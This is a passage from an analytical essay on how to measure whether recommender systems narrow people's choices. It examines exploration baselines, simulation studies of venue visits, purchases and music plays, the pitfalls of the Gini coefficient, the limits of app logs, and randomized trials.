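A single baseline for everyone would misjudge the least and most exploratory people. With γ at 0.21, someone with a ρ of 0.3 finds about 35 new items in their first 200 choices, and someone with a ρ of 0.9 finds about 86. If the baseline were the 61 items expected at a ρ of 0.6, the less exploratory person would fall nearly five standard deviations below it even without a recommender.

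Estimating ρ separately for each person solves this problem when records are long. After 50 choices, however, the standard error on a ρ of 0.6 is about 0.11, twice what it is after 362 choices. When records are short, the researcher can combine each person's estimate with the average for similar people, giving the average more weight the shorter the record. Explorers and keepers are natural groups to use.

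Grouping people by ρ makes more sense for a baseline of the new-item rate, since a keeper may still try many things once. The explorer and keeper profiles are better suited to baselines for how quickly people's regular items change.

Profiles can mislead when researchers use them as an outcome. Explorers are by definition the top fifth on *R*, so even if a recommender halved everyone's *R*, the share of explorers would stay the same.

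The thresholds therefore have to stay fixed. The researcher finds the value of *R* that marks off the top fifth of users during the baseline period and applies the same value later. If 20% of users were above it before the recommender arrived and 12% are above it afterwards, measured exploration has fallen. The two periods should contain similar numbers of choices, because chance affects *R* less in longer records. Fewer users then have extreme values, so the share above the threshold can shrink even if behaviour hasn't changed.

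If a researcher follows the original explorers over time, their next scores will tend to be closer to the average, even with frozen thresholds, because some of them qualified partly by luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The effect can be large. Suppose *R* follows a bell curve and half of its variation in one stretch is luck. The top fifth will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in that stretch and only 0.7 in the next. About 57% of the original explorers will have dropped below the frozen threshold, and an equal number of other people will have risen above it. A researcher who watched only one group would conclude that the recommender had narrowed most of the explorers or broadened the keepers, depending on the group.

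The researcher can assign profiles using one stretch of the record, fit the baseline to the next and test the recommender on a third. The luck that made someone look like an explorer in the first stretch then has much less effect on the baseline. The researcher can also repeat the whole analysis on people whose recommender did not change, classifying them in the same way. If the explorers in this group cut back on exploring just as much, the drop is not evidence that the recommender narrowed people's choices.

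## Simulations that add a recommender to the model

Researchers can simulate the same person over the same months twice, once with a recommender and once without. Several teams have done this with a shared design. At each choice, a simulated person follows the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses unaided by a fixed rule. The run with η = 0 is the baseline, so any conclusion about narrowing depends on how realistic the rule for unaided choice is.

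### Simulated New Yorkers

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, used EPR to model the choices people make without a recommender. Their data are Foursquare check-ins in New York from April 2012 to February 2013. After removing homes, offices and transport, they had 166,306 check-ins by 1,083 people at 23,459 venues. They trained each recommender on the first 210 days and simulated the other 94.

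The simulation works through the real visits of those 94 days in order. It keeps each visit's person, time and category (such as "restaurant") and replaces only the venue. For each visit, it draws a distance from the real distribution of trip lengths and lists the venues of the right category within that distance. With probability η, the recommender scores these venues and the person picks one from the top of the ranking, with higher-scoring venues more likely to be picked. Otherwise, EPR determines whether the person returns to a venue they know or explores. Explorers go to an unvisited venue within the same distance and are more likely to pick one in an area with many other venues. Every week, the recommender retrains on the original data plus all the simulated visits so far.

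The researchers tried seven recommenders at six adoption rates, from 0 to 1. One of the simplest, ItemKNN, suggests venues similar to those a person has already visited. The one with the strongest effects, MultiVAE, is a neural network that compresses a person's history into a short numerical summary and uses that summary to predict other venues the person is likely to visit.

Individuals spread their visits more evenly across venues under all seven recommenders, and more so the more often they followed the recommendations. The average individual Gini coefficient was about 0.2 without a recommender and about 0.09 when everyone always followed MultiVAE. But always following MultiVAE also raised the collective Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly all visits are spread over venues, by about 47%, to 0.7. Three of the other recommenders also concentrated visits sharply, while ItemKNN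 lowered the collective coefficient by about 7% at full adoption.

In the run without a recommender, one simulated person, User 900, made most visits to two venues in Midtown Manhattan and had an individual Gini of 0.41. With MultiVAE, User 900's visits were scattered across the city and the Gini was 0.19. With ItemKNN, it was 0.37, close to the baseline. The researchers repeated the simulation with check-ins from Tokyo and found much the same main results.

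### How each person's variety can rise while the city's falls

Suppose ten people each have a different favourite café and visit it ten times. Each café gets ten visits, so the collective Gini is 0. A recommender then sends everyone to the same five cafés, twice each. Each person now visits five cafés instead of one, but those five get 20 visits each and the other five get none, so the collective Gini rises to 0.5.

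Mauro and colleagues looked for this pattern in their results for MultiVAE. They ranked venues by how many different people had visited them in the first 210 days. The top tenth accounted for 33% of links between a visitor and a venue in that period, counting repeat visits once. In the simulation with full adoption, the same venues received 57% of new links, so the places people discovered were often the same ones.

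The two percentages don't isolate the recommender's effect, because the first covers every link people had formed and the second covers only new ones. A fair comparison would need the percentage for new links in the run without a recommender, which the researchers do not report. Real people also favour popular places when they explore, as the density version of EPR assumes, so some of the 57% would probably occur without a recommender.

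Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence. Among the 50 most active people, patterns of visits to the 50 busiest venues grew more alike as adoption of MultiVAE rose, but stayed about as different as before under ItemKNN. Fleder and Hosanagar had described the same combination in shops, where each person's choices become more varied but choices overall become more concentrated. The Spotify podcast experiment found the opposite. The simulation shows how the combination seen in shops can arise, and the ItemKNN results show that it depends on the recommender.

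### How good is the EPR baseline?

Mauro and colleagues gave everyone a ρ of 0.6 and a γ of 0.21, which Song and colleagues had estimated from phone records in 2010, and did not refit either parameter to the check-ins. The phone records were too coarse to separate neighbouring venues, and they also included home and work. If 60% of someone's moves are to home or the office and 20% are to new places, then new places make up 50% of the moves that remain once home and office are removed. Both differences suggest that the baseline explores too little, which would make the recommenders look better at broadening people's choices than they are.

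The category rule, by contrast, leads to more exploration. If a simulated person is due to return to a familiar museum but has never visited one, they look for a known venue in a broader category, and explore if there isn't one. The baseline's low Gini of 0.2 may reflect this extra exploration. If check-ins were spread evenly over the period, the average person made about 48 in 94 days. Under plain EPR, such a person, starting from an empty list, would visit about 19 venues, and the Gini would be about 0.5.

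It is not clear which error is larger. The researchers had the real venues for the same 94 days, so they could have checked whether the run without a recommender reproduced people's actual evenness, but they compared the individual Gini only between simulated runs.

A bigger problem is that the recommender replaces EPR's preferential returns, which make visits uneven by favouring the places visited most. For a person who knows 100 venues, 23% of unaided choices in EPR are explorations and 77% are returns. If the person follows the recommender 40% of the time, these returns make up only 46% of all choices, and at full adoption there are none. Almost anything that replaced them would therefore lower the individual Gini, including a random pick from nearby venues.

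People who use a restaurant app still have a regular lunch place. A more realistic simulation would leave return visits unchanged and let the recommender choose only which new venue a person visits when exploring. The number of distinct venues each person visits would then stay the same on average at every adoption rate, although people could still converge on the same ones. To let the recommender affect how often people explore, the researchers would need evidence about when people override their habits.

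Following a recommendation is also different from exploring. In the pseudocode in *The Urban Impact of AI* (Mauro and Pappalardo, 2025, preprint), the recommender can choose any venue of the right category within range, including those the person has already visited. A recommender that rotated someone among five familiar restaurants would lower their Gini coefficient without showing them anything new. Some of MultiVAE's suggestions were certainly new to people, but the preprint does not report how many distinct venues each person visited, which is the figure needed to detect narrowing.

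The simulated recommenders were also fairly weak at predicting where people went. The researchers gave each person one list of 20 suggested venues and compared it with the person's actual visits over the 94 days. The average hit rate was 28% for the best recommender and 17% for ItemKNN. A commercial system with richer data might predict return visits better and so suggest more familiar places. Mauro and colleagues present the work as a what-if analysis and its results as conjectures to test on real platforms.

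### Shoppers and listeners over two years

Barlacchi and colleagues ran a longer simulation on two other kinds of data, Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm plays by 366. The items are product categories on Amazon and artists on Last.fm, so a shopper who switches coffee brands has not chosen a new item. They simulated 24 months with eight recommenders, which they retrained every month, and kept each person's number of daily choices the same as in the real data.

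They found that, at the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners' choices were more even at higher adoption rates, whichever recommender was used. On Amazon the differences were small, and some recommenders made choices slightly less even at moderate adoption rates. Collective concentration changed more on Amazon than on Last.fm. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective Gini on Amazon rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 at full adoption, while on Last.fm it changed little. The average overlap between two shoppers' purchases more than doubled under three of the recommenders, while the overlap between two listeners' choices rose by at most 15%.

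When the researchers then followed each adoption rate over time, the result seemed to reverse, with individual Gini coefficients rising month after month "for all adoption rates" on both services. They concluded that the gain in individual diversity was illusory and that the feedback loop steadily narrows what people consume.

Barlacchi and colleagues report that choices become more uneven to a similar degree at every rate, including zero, where there are no recommendations. Only the difference between a run with recommendations and the run without them is evidence of the recommender's effect.

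These invented figures have the shape they describe:

| | Individual Gini at the start | After two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations (η = 0) | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Mostly recommendations (η = 0.8) | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Difference | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

Both groups become less even by the same amount, so the recommender doesn't affect the trend. It does affect the level, and people who use it remain the more even group after two years. If the real curves are not quite parallel, the number to report is the change in the gap between them.

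The comparison across adoption rates was therefore the better way to judge the recommender. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues had relied on it in an earlier version of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) that used only Amazon data. They concluded then that the feedback loop leads individuals to buy a wider range of products, mainly among medium and heavy buyers.

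### Why choices become uneven without recommendations

Part of the rise comes simply from longer records, which make choices more uneven in the EPR model too.

The rule for unaided choice adds to this. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, a person choosing alone picks from a set of candidates. Of these, 40% are the items most popular with everyone, 40% are the person's own most frequent choices and 20% are random items they have never tried. Each candidate *i* gets a score

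$$V_i = c + G\,\log(1+s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{1+s_i} + \xi_i$$

where $s_i$ is the item's popularity with all users, *G* is the person's own Gini coefficient so far, λ sets a bonus for rare items and $\xi_i$ is random noise. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to $e^{V_i/\tau}$, where τ is larger for people who explored more in the training data. The constant *c*, the person's average number of interactions, is the same for every candidate and so has no effect on the choice.

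The second term makes popular items more attractive to people whose choices are already uneven. If τ is 1 and we ignore the rarity bonus and the noise, an item about 100 times as popular as another is four times as likely to be chosen by someone with a *G* of 0.3, and 16 times as likely by someone with a *G* of 0.6. The rule therefore contains a feedback loop even when the recommender is off, because uneven choices strengthen the pull of popular items, which can make choices more uneven still.

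It also differs from EPR in both ways that matter here. Nothing makes exploration fall as the number of known items grows, since unfamiliar items always make up at least a fifth of the candidates. The score also does not depend on how often the person has chosen an item before. Once two of a listener's favourites are on the candidate list, the one they have played 200 times has no advantage over the one they have played 20 times, unless it is also more popular with everyone else.

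### Why the Gini coefficient misleads

Both teams calculate a person's Gini coefficient using only the items that person has chosen, so each new item changes the set of items across which the coefficient measures inequality.

Suppose a listener has played ten artists five times each. All the counts are equal, so the Gini is 0. The listener then tries five new artists, once each. There are now 15 artists and 55 plays. Each of the ten old artists has four more plays than each of the five new ones, and the formula counts every pair twice, so

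$$G = \frac{2 \times 10 \times 5 \times 4}{2 \times 15^2 \times 55/15} = \frac{400}{1650} \approx 0.24.$$

The Gini coefficient indicates a loss of diversity even though the listener has explored. If they then play each of the five newer artists four more times and try nobody else, all 15 artists have five plays and the coefficient returns to 0. That indicates a gain in diversity, although the listener made those 20 choices without exploring.

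| Stage | Plays | Distinct artists | New artists at this stage | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten artists, five plays each | 50 | 10 | – | 0 |
| Five new artists, one play each | 55 | 15 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Four more plays of each newer artist | 75 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Barlacchi and colleagues found a case like the last row. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered individual Gini coefficients, but popular artists gained almost no new listeners. They concluded that people had redistributed their plays among artists they already knew, and warned against taking the lower coefficient as a sign of exploration. The warning applies just as much to the New York results. It also applies to the rise in Gini over time, because listeners who keep adding artists they play only once would be expected to show a rising Gini.

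Counting unplayed artists as zeros makes the Gini change in the right direction, but only slightly. With a catalogue of 100 artists, the same five discoveries lower it from 0.90 to 0.89. With the 9,254 artists in the Last.fm simulation, the change would appear only in the fourth decimal place.

Counting distinct items avoids both problems if the runs being compared contain the same number of choices. They do in these simulations, because each person makes as many choices as in the real data. Barlacchi and colleagues plot how much of the catalogue each person covers, but only at adoption rates of 0.2 and 0.8, which leaves out the run without recommendations.

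### Using people's real visits as the alternative

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* uses recorded trips instead of a rule for unaided choice, so a simulated person who ignores the recommender goes where they really went. The trips come from GPS records collected in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago between October 2016 and March 2017, and the simulation covers 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each area. Only the destinations of food trips could change. To account for restaurants filling up, the simulation stopped recommending a venue until the next week once it had reached 1.5 times its usual number of visits for the week.

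The simulation covers three years by repeating each resident's six-month schedule. Every week, the recommender retrains on the previous four months of visits, including those it influenced. The researchers also ran each recommender trained only once, at the start. Everything else is the same, so any difference between the two runs comes from retraining.

They measured the share of food venues that no simulated resident had visited in the past three months. The figures for Boston are averages over the last six months of the simulation:

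| Recommender | What it ranks venues by | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Unvisited, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own past visits | 46% | 15% |
| ItemKNN | Similarity to venues the resident has visited | 21% | 5% |
| UserKNN | Visits by similar people | 62% | 19% |
| Markov | Where everyone tends to go next | 47% | 12% |

Across the four areas, retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues. The limits on distance and capacity explain very few of them, since only 3% of Boston's venues went unvisited when residents picked at random among the venues within reach.

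UR-POI is the clearest case of a recommender that narrows each person's choices. It suggests only venues the resident has already visited, and in the main runs residents follow every suggestion, so they never eat anywhere new. Retraining then shortens the list of venues it can suggest to each resident. For example, if a restaurant gets 2% of someone's food trips and they make 100 such trips in four months, there is a 13% probability (0.98^100) that they will miss it by chance for the next four months. If they do, it drops out of the training data and cannot come back. If the recommender were trained only once, the restaurant would stay on the list.

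UserKNN leaves even more venues empty, but it does so by directing people to the same places. Under UserKNN and Markov, the similarity between residents' visits was 4.4 to 6.2 times its real level. Half of a city's restaurants can therefore end up empty either because each person visits fewer places or because residents' choices become more alike, and a count of empty venues cannot distinguish the two.

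UR-POI was also the most accurate of the four recommenders at predicting real visits that the researchers had held back from training. This is unsurprising, because people mostly go back to places they know. But a platform that chose among these four by accuracy on past behaviour would pick the one that never suggests a new place.

The researchers reduced the losses with a simple bonus for venues with few recent visitors. In Boston, the share of unvisited venues fell by between 54% and 75%, while accuracy fell by no more than 15%. The bonus helped even with UR-POI, where it could only promote familiar places before they dropped off a resident's list.

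Mauro and colleagues found that retraining mattered much less. Switching from weekly to daily retraining slightly weakened the effects in New York, and discarding old visits as new ones arrived made almost no difference. This is probably because the simulation was short. In 94 days, simulated visits could replace less than half of the 210 days of real ones. In the four-city study, by contrast, no real food visits by the simulated residents remained in the training data after the first four months of full adoption.

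With data on real visits, researchers can also separate the recommender's initial effect from the effect of retraining. The four-city researchers did this for income segregation, measured on a scale from 0 (a person shares venues equally with all four income groups) to 1 (a person meets only one group). In Boston, the average was 0.291 for people's real visits, about 0.307 with UR-POI trained once, and 0.353 with weekly retraining. Retraining therefore caused about three-quarters of the increase. The study does not report the same calculation for distinct venues per person, which would test narrowing directly.

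### Choosing among the three baselines

The baselines differ in what they assume about exploration and in whether past recommendations can affect a person's later unaided choices.

| Baseline | Exploration as the number of known items grows | Fitted to each person | Effect of past recommendations on unaided choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR with the 2010 parameters | Falls | Visit history only | Recommended venues join the list and attract returns |
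| Scored candidates (Amazon and Last.fm) | No built-in fall | Visit history and a personal τ | Recommended items can become candidates |
| Real visits, repeated | As recorded for six months, then none | Fully | None |

Real visits are the most trustworthy for a short simulation because they include each person's habits, bursts of exploration and seasonal changes. But they also include the influence of any recommender people were already using, and they can't change in response to the simulation. If the recommender introduces someone to a restaurant they love, that person would probably start going there unprompted, but in the simulation their unprompted visits are still the ones they made in 2016.

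Repeating the schedule creates a more serious problem for measuring narrowing, because the baseline contains no new places after the first six months. Its new-item rate is therefore zero for the remaining two and a half years, so almost any recommender would seem to broaden people's choices, even one that suggested a single new restaurant a year.

EPR is better suited to long simulations because its exploration rate declines without reaching zero and a recommended place can become a habit. The version in the New York study needs a ρ for each person and a γ fitted to check-ins. The researchers could then compare the run without a recommender with people's real visits over the same weeks, and use the longer simulation only if the number of distinct venues matched. The scored-candidate rule would need the same check but seems less likely to pass, because its scores don't directly depend on how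 many items a person already knows or on a long history with one favourite.

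## Why app records cannot separate recommendation from habit

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the adoption rate η and can rerun the same months without recommendations. A real record covers only one run, usually with an unknown η. Records of app use are also limited because they count apps, while most recommenders rank things inside an app.

### What an app log contains

Each row of the app data that De Nadai and colleagues analysed contains a user's ID, a date, an app's name, the total time the person spent in the app and how many times they opened it. Suppose someone opens a video app three times on Tuesday and watches 120 clips. That adds one row, which doesn't show what the person watched, which channels the clips came from or which clips the person scrolled past. If 36 of the clips watched came from channels new to the person, and only 12 did on a Tuesday a month later, the two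 rows can be identical apart from the date.

A person's profile can therefore be misleading. Someone who has used the same ten apps for years counts as a keeper, even if they discover a new channel every day inside one of them. A football fan who keeps installing new streaming apps to follow the same club counts as an explorer, even if they watch nothing else. If someone replaces five newspaper apps with one news feed that carries those papers and 20 others, their app capacity falls by four while the number of papers they can read rises from five to 25.

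The problem is worst for some of the most heavily used apps. People used WhatsApp and Facebook more continuously than any other apps, which the researchers suggest may be because such services become more useful as more people join. Facebook's feed is a recommender, but the log records years of scrolling through it only as continued use of one app.

An app log doesn't record why someone chose an app. They may have found it through an app store's recommendations, an advert or a friend. If they start adopting fewer apps, the log shows the decline but not whether the store's recommender contributed to it.

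### One observed rate, three explanations

Item-level logs record each song, video or article, so they can at least reveal a fall in the new-item rate. Suppose a listener knows 100 artists and now plays a new one 18% of the time. To see what could produce that rate, we can use the rule from the New York simulation by Mauro and colleagues, in which a person follows the recommender with probability η and otherwise chooses by EPR. If *q* is the share of followed recommendations that lead to a new item, the observed new-item rate is

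$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-\eta)\,\rho S^{-\gamma} + \eta q.$$

With *S* = 100 and γ = 0.21, someone with a ρ of 0.6 would explore on about 23% of unaided choices. At least three explanations fit the observed 18%:

| Explanation | ρ | η | *q* | Rate at 100 artists | Rate at 1,000 artists, if *q* stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light use of a very repetitive recommender | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7% | 18% | 11.9% |
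| Heavy use of a less repetitive recommender | 0.6 | 0.6 | 15% | 18% | 14.5% |
| A less exploratory person with no recommender | 0.47 | 0 | – | 18% | 11.1% |

In the first two rows, the recommender has lowered the new-artist rate by nearly five percentage points. In the third, there is no recommender. Its ρ of 0.47 is plausible, since Song and colleagues found that people's values varied around an average of 0.6. The recommender could also have broadened the person's choices. With a ρ of 0.4, an η of 0.5 and a *q* of 21%, the observed rate is again 18%, but it would have been 15% without the recommender.

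Whether choices have narrowed depends on ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the shortfall is the same whether η is 0.3 or 0.6. The values of η and *q* only show how the shortfall came about.

A longer record may not help much. By the time the listener knows 1,000 artists, after roughly 7,000 more plays, the first and third explanations still differ by less than one percentage point. If *q* also falls as the list grows, so that *q* = κ*S*^−γ for some constant κ, the equation becomes

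$$P_{\text{obs}} = \left[(1-\eta)\rho + \eta\kappa\right]S^{-\gamma}.$$

This is EPR with a different ρ. All three explanations then predict the same new-item rate at every *S*, so that rate alone cannot distinguish them.

To choose between them, a researcher needs to know which choices followed a recommendation and how many of those were new items, both of which a platform can log. The researcher also needs to know what the person would have chosen without the recommendation, which no log contains. The equation assumes that recommendations replace a random sample of a person's choices, which we have good reasons to doubt.

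### Who follows recommendations

People differ widely in how much they use recommendations. In the Deezer data from Villermet and colleagues, 62% of listeners belonged to a group whose typical member chose 94% of plays without recommendations. The group that relied most on algorithms made up 11% of listeners, and its typical member got 58% of plays from algorithms and another 6% from playlists compiled by Deezer's staff.

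*Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (Shakespeare and Roth, 2021) followed 2,701 Deezer users for about two years and grouped them by how much they relied on recommendations. The number of distinct songs was about 15% of the number of plays among users who relied least on recommendations, and 23% among those who relied most on algorithmic ones. Both groups averaged about 19,000 plays, so the amount of listening does not explain the difference, but an existing taste for variety could.

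Comparing heavy and light users will make the recommender seem to broaden choices if explorers use recommendations more than keepers do, and to narrow them if keepers use recommendations more. The error can be large. For example, if the recommender has no effect but heavy users have an average ρ of 0.7 and light users 0.5, their new-item rates at 100 known items will be 27% and 19%.

A high η may also reflect inattention. Shakespeare and Roth scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how often listeners later sought out songs that the algorithm had first played them. The score was 0.25 among those who relied least on recommendations and 0.09 among those who relied most. Shakespeare and Roth compare the latter group's listening to leaving the radio on. If a service keeps playing recommended songs while someone cooks dinner, the log records dozens of followed recommendations, even though the person only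 left the music on.

### Recommendations that repeat a habit

A recommender trained on someone's past choices will often suggest what they were about to choose anyway, so a low *q* may mean only that the recommender has copied a habit. Moscati and colleagues note that people stream familiar music more often than unfamiliar music, which gives a platform a commercial reason to recommend songs its users already know. But platforms also have a reason to recommend unfamiliar songs, since users find recommendations more useful and satisfying when they include something new.

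*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) used sudden surges in visits to particular Amazon products as natural experiments to estimate how often recommendations changed where shoppers went. On those products, only about a quarter of clicks on "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations were causal; shoppers would probably have found the other items anyway. If the same fraction applied to a listener with an η of 0.6, recommendations would have changed only 15% of the plays. Music may well differ from shopping, but attributing every followed recommendation to the recommender exaggerates its influence.

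It also matters which choices the recommendations replace. Suppose a listener makes 100 plays, 23 of them of new artists, and the service then adds a row of suggestions to its home screen. In this invented example, the listener takes 30 plays from that row, but their overall mix of new and familiar artists stays the same:

| What the suggestions replace | New artists among 30 recommended plays | New artists among 70 own choices | New-item rate in own choices | Overall new-item rate |
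|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only returns to favourites | 0 | 23 | 33% | 23% |
| Mostly discoveries | 20 | 3 | 4% | 23% |

The recommender changed only how the listener reached the music. But a researcher who used the listener's own choices as the baseline would find severe narrowing in the first row, from 33% to 23%. In the second row, the recommender would seem to have broadened the listening of someone who hardly explores.

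Both patterns may occur in practice. Villermet and colleagues found that people repeated songs most in the mode of access they used most, and explored more in the others. If someone mainly uses algorithmic recommendations, a baseline fitted to the choices they make themselves would therefore tend to be too high and produce false narrowing. If they mostly choose for themselves, the baseline would tend to be too low and hide real narrowing. Part of the extra repetition is arithmetic, though, because the share of distinct songs falls as plays accumulate in any mode.

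### Baselines with no untouched period

Fitting ρ to choices made before the recommender was introduced would avoid this problem, but app records seldom cover such a period. The listeners Shakespeare and Roth studied all registered with Deezer in September 2017, so their records could start from their first days on the service. But Deezer already offered recommendations by then, and its log did not include what they had listened to elsewhere.

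Suppose a listener's ρ would be 0.6 without recommendations, but from the first day the recommender keeps the rate of new artists at the level expected for a ρ of 0.47. A researcher who fits the baseline to the first year will get 0.47, and the second year will match it, so the researcher will miss narrowing that was present throughout the record. If the recommender instead broadened the listener's choices during the first year, the baseline would be too high, and a later return to the listener's usual habits would look like narrowing.

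Even very large experiments may lack a group that receives no recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. Some had a frozen version of the recommender, while others received every improvement made over 60 days. The comparison measures the effect of the improvements, but it cannot show what either group would have watched without recommendations.

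Past recommendations can also change people's tastes. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, modelled people whose preferences drift towards whatever is recommended by an algorithm designed for fixed preferences. They found that algorithms that rely more on what has already worked, and try fewer new recommendations, can polarise users' preferences. This result is theoretical and does not show how quickly real tastes change. But if recommendations do change tastes, switching the recommender off would not immediately restore people's earlier behaviour.

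People who never use recommendations are not a clean comparison group. Pappalardo and colleagues point out in their survey that recommendations still affect them indirectly, through other users' choices. For example, someone who avoids algorithmic playlists may still hear about new music from a friend who uses them.

Recommendations also add to the list of items a person knows, which lowers the exploration rate that EPR predicts. Suppose our listener would have known only 60 artists without the recommender, instead of 100. With a ρ of 0.6, the expected new-artist rate would then be 25% instead of 23%. The recommender has introduced this person to 40 extra artists, but comparing only current new-artist rates would suggest that it had narrowed their choices.

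Users' ages, the season and the catalogue can also change between the baseline period and the test. As a group of users ages, app records could falsely suggest that a recommender is narrowing their choices, while music records could hide real narrowing. A baseline fitted in December can make choices in January falsely appear to have been narrowed. A growing catalogue can hide narrowing, and the removal of a large label's music can be mistaken for it.

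### Choices credited to the wrong source

Deezer labels a play as organic even if a recommendation introduced the listener to the song. Shakespeare and Roth reassigned such plays to whichever kind of recommendation had introduced the song. This markedly increased the share of listening classed as algorithmic and staff-curated in all four of their groups.

The shift came from a fairly small number of songs. By the study's weighted measure, songs first heard through algorithmic recommendations made up about 1% of the distinct songs played organically in the least algorithmic group and about 8% in the most algorithmic group. But a few adopted songs can account for many plays. If someone discovers ten songs through recommendations and then searches for each one 15 times, the app labels ten plays as recommended and 150 as organic. The recorded η is too low, and the researcher mistakes favourites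 that came from the recommender for independent habits.

Tracing a song to its first recommendation can also give the recommender too much credit, because the listener may have heard the song on the radio first. Shakespeare and Roth partly allowed for this by giving less weight to songs the service had recommended several times before the listener looked for them. A song recommended four times counted half as much as one recommended once. They did not trace songs in the other direction, from a listener's own choices into later recommendations, and plays of those recommended songs make η too high as a measure of influence.

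Lists of recommended items also have problems as labels. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) studied six months of logs from a mobile news app. For 11,440 clicks, there was a list of articles the app recommended to the same person that day. Only 11.3% of the clicked articles were on that list. The log did not record whether the list existed before the click or whether the reader saw it.

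Park calculated that 9.1% of clicks would match by chance, given the lengths of the lists and the pool of articles recommended to anyone that day. η is about 0.11 if every match counts as a followed recommendation, but about 0.02 if only the excess over chance counts. Neither figure includes the influence of other parts of the app that might also be personalised. Nearly two-thirds of clicks came through headline sections, and about 10% of those that Park could check were for articles also on the reader's recommendation list. It is impossible to tell from the log whether the list influenced those clicks.

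Comparing the variety of recommendations with the variety of clicks also cannot separate recommendation from habit. The recommended articles covered news categories much more evenly than the clicked ones. But most of this gap disappeared when Park randomly reduced each person's recommendations to the number of articles they had clicked, and among people with at least ten clicks it was close to zero. Clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations on another measure, which gives more weight to a person's largest categories. That could reflect readers' preferences, the headline sections or both.

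### What partial remedies leave unresolved

A researcher could compare a person's months of heavy recommender use with their months of light use. This removes lasting differences between people, so a naturally high or low ρ no longer distorts the result. The comparison does not account for seasonal or catalogue changes, or for any influence the recommender already had in both periods. People may also turn to recommendations when they are bored with their favourites. Their new-item rate would then have risen anyway, so the recommender would seem to broaden choices more than it does.

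Another approach is to compare people with similar profiles, such as explorers who follow many recommendations and explorers who follow few. If both groups use the same service over the same dates, they have the same catalogue and seasonal changes. Matching people on a detailed history should work better than using two or three broad profiles. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) tested this idea for peer influence, using a large field experiment as the benchmark. Adjusting for thousands of earlier behaviours reduced the bias, but many of the best methods still overestimated the effect.

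Matching can also remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. If a recommender has turned some keepers into explorers, their profiles will match those of people who were explorers all along. Comparing the two groups then misses the broadening that has already happened. Profiles from app records are especially unsuitable for matching, since someone can be a keeper of apps and an explorer of songs.

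Labels for the source of each choice rule out more explanations. In the Yandex music data from Ploshkin and colleagues, the overall share of recommended listens is 0.49. Suppose a listener has that η and an observed new-artist rate of 18%. A ρ of 0.6 would require a *q* of about 13%. The researcher can measure *q* directly. If *q* is 18%, the listener's own choices also have a new-artist rate of 18%, which points to a ρ of 0.47 and no narrowing. The data also record how much of each track played, so the researcher can exclude recommended songs that the listener quickly skipped.

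But this inference works only if the listener's own choices resemble the ones they would have made in place of the recommended songs. We cannot tell from the labels whether this is true, or whether earlier recommendations shaped the listener's present habits. Tracing songs back to their source helps with the second problem, but only as far back as the log goes.

Some logs include recommendations that were not personalised. *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders* (2021) describes the Piki dataset, in which the app picked 34% of songs at random and the other 66% from each user's previous choices. Researchers can therefore compare how people react to personalised and random songs. But the app chose the songs that users rated, so the ratings show which unfamiliar songs people like, not how often they would look for something unfamiliar themselves. Researchers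 therefore cannot use these ratings to estimate ρ.

Economists try to separate recommendation from habit with models of demand. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates what Netflix viewers want while accounting for the influence of recommendations and viewers' tendency to stick with earlier choices. Its model can then simulate what viewers would choose from a different catalogue. A similar model could estimate what our listener would have played without a recommender, but its estimate would depend on how it divides past plays between recommendation and habit.

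## What experiments and platform logs have found

Researchers using a model of demand have to estimate how much of a person's past behaviour was habit. A platform can avoid that problem by withholding recommendations from a random sample of its users. Those users choose from the same catalogue at the same times of year as everyone else and have, on average, the same habits, so their choices show what the others would have chosen without recommendations. Few published trials withhold recommendations entirely. In most, the control group gets another kind of recommendation, and hardly any trial reports the number of distinct items or the new-item rate.

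### Trials that switched recommendations off

In August 2013, a large North American retailer tested recommendations on its Canadian website for two weeks. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed the records of 1,138,238 visitors. About a tenth saw a panel of other products viewed by people who had viewed the current product. Another tenth saw a similar panel based on purchases, and everyone else saw no panel. Both panels concentrated the shop's sales on fewer kinds of product, but neither made individual customers' purchases more concentrated. Customers explored new product categories, but similar customers explored the same ones.

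The evidence on individuals is weak. Only 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most buyers bought a single item. Lee and Hosanagar's individual Gini coefficient counts everything a customer did not buy as a zero, so the averages for all three groups were about 0.998 and differed by less than 0.0001. Fitting EPR would not have helped, because nobody can estimate a person's ρ from two or three purchases. The panels also left out products the customer had already viewed or bought, so every suggestion was new to the customer. A recommender built this way can hardly lower anyone's new-item rate, whatever its effect on total sales.

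A browser's new-tab page is a much simpler recommender that usually shows icons for sites the user has visited often or recently. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (Bharadhwaj and Srivastava, 2018) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers used a Firefox extension that replaced this page for two months. Every five days, the researchers could switch the page between four settings without telling the volunteers: the browser's usual icons, the most visited sites, the least visited sites or a blank page. The average volunteer visited 15% more distinct sites with the blank page than with the usual icons, and all 80 visited more.

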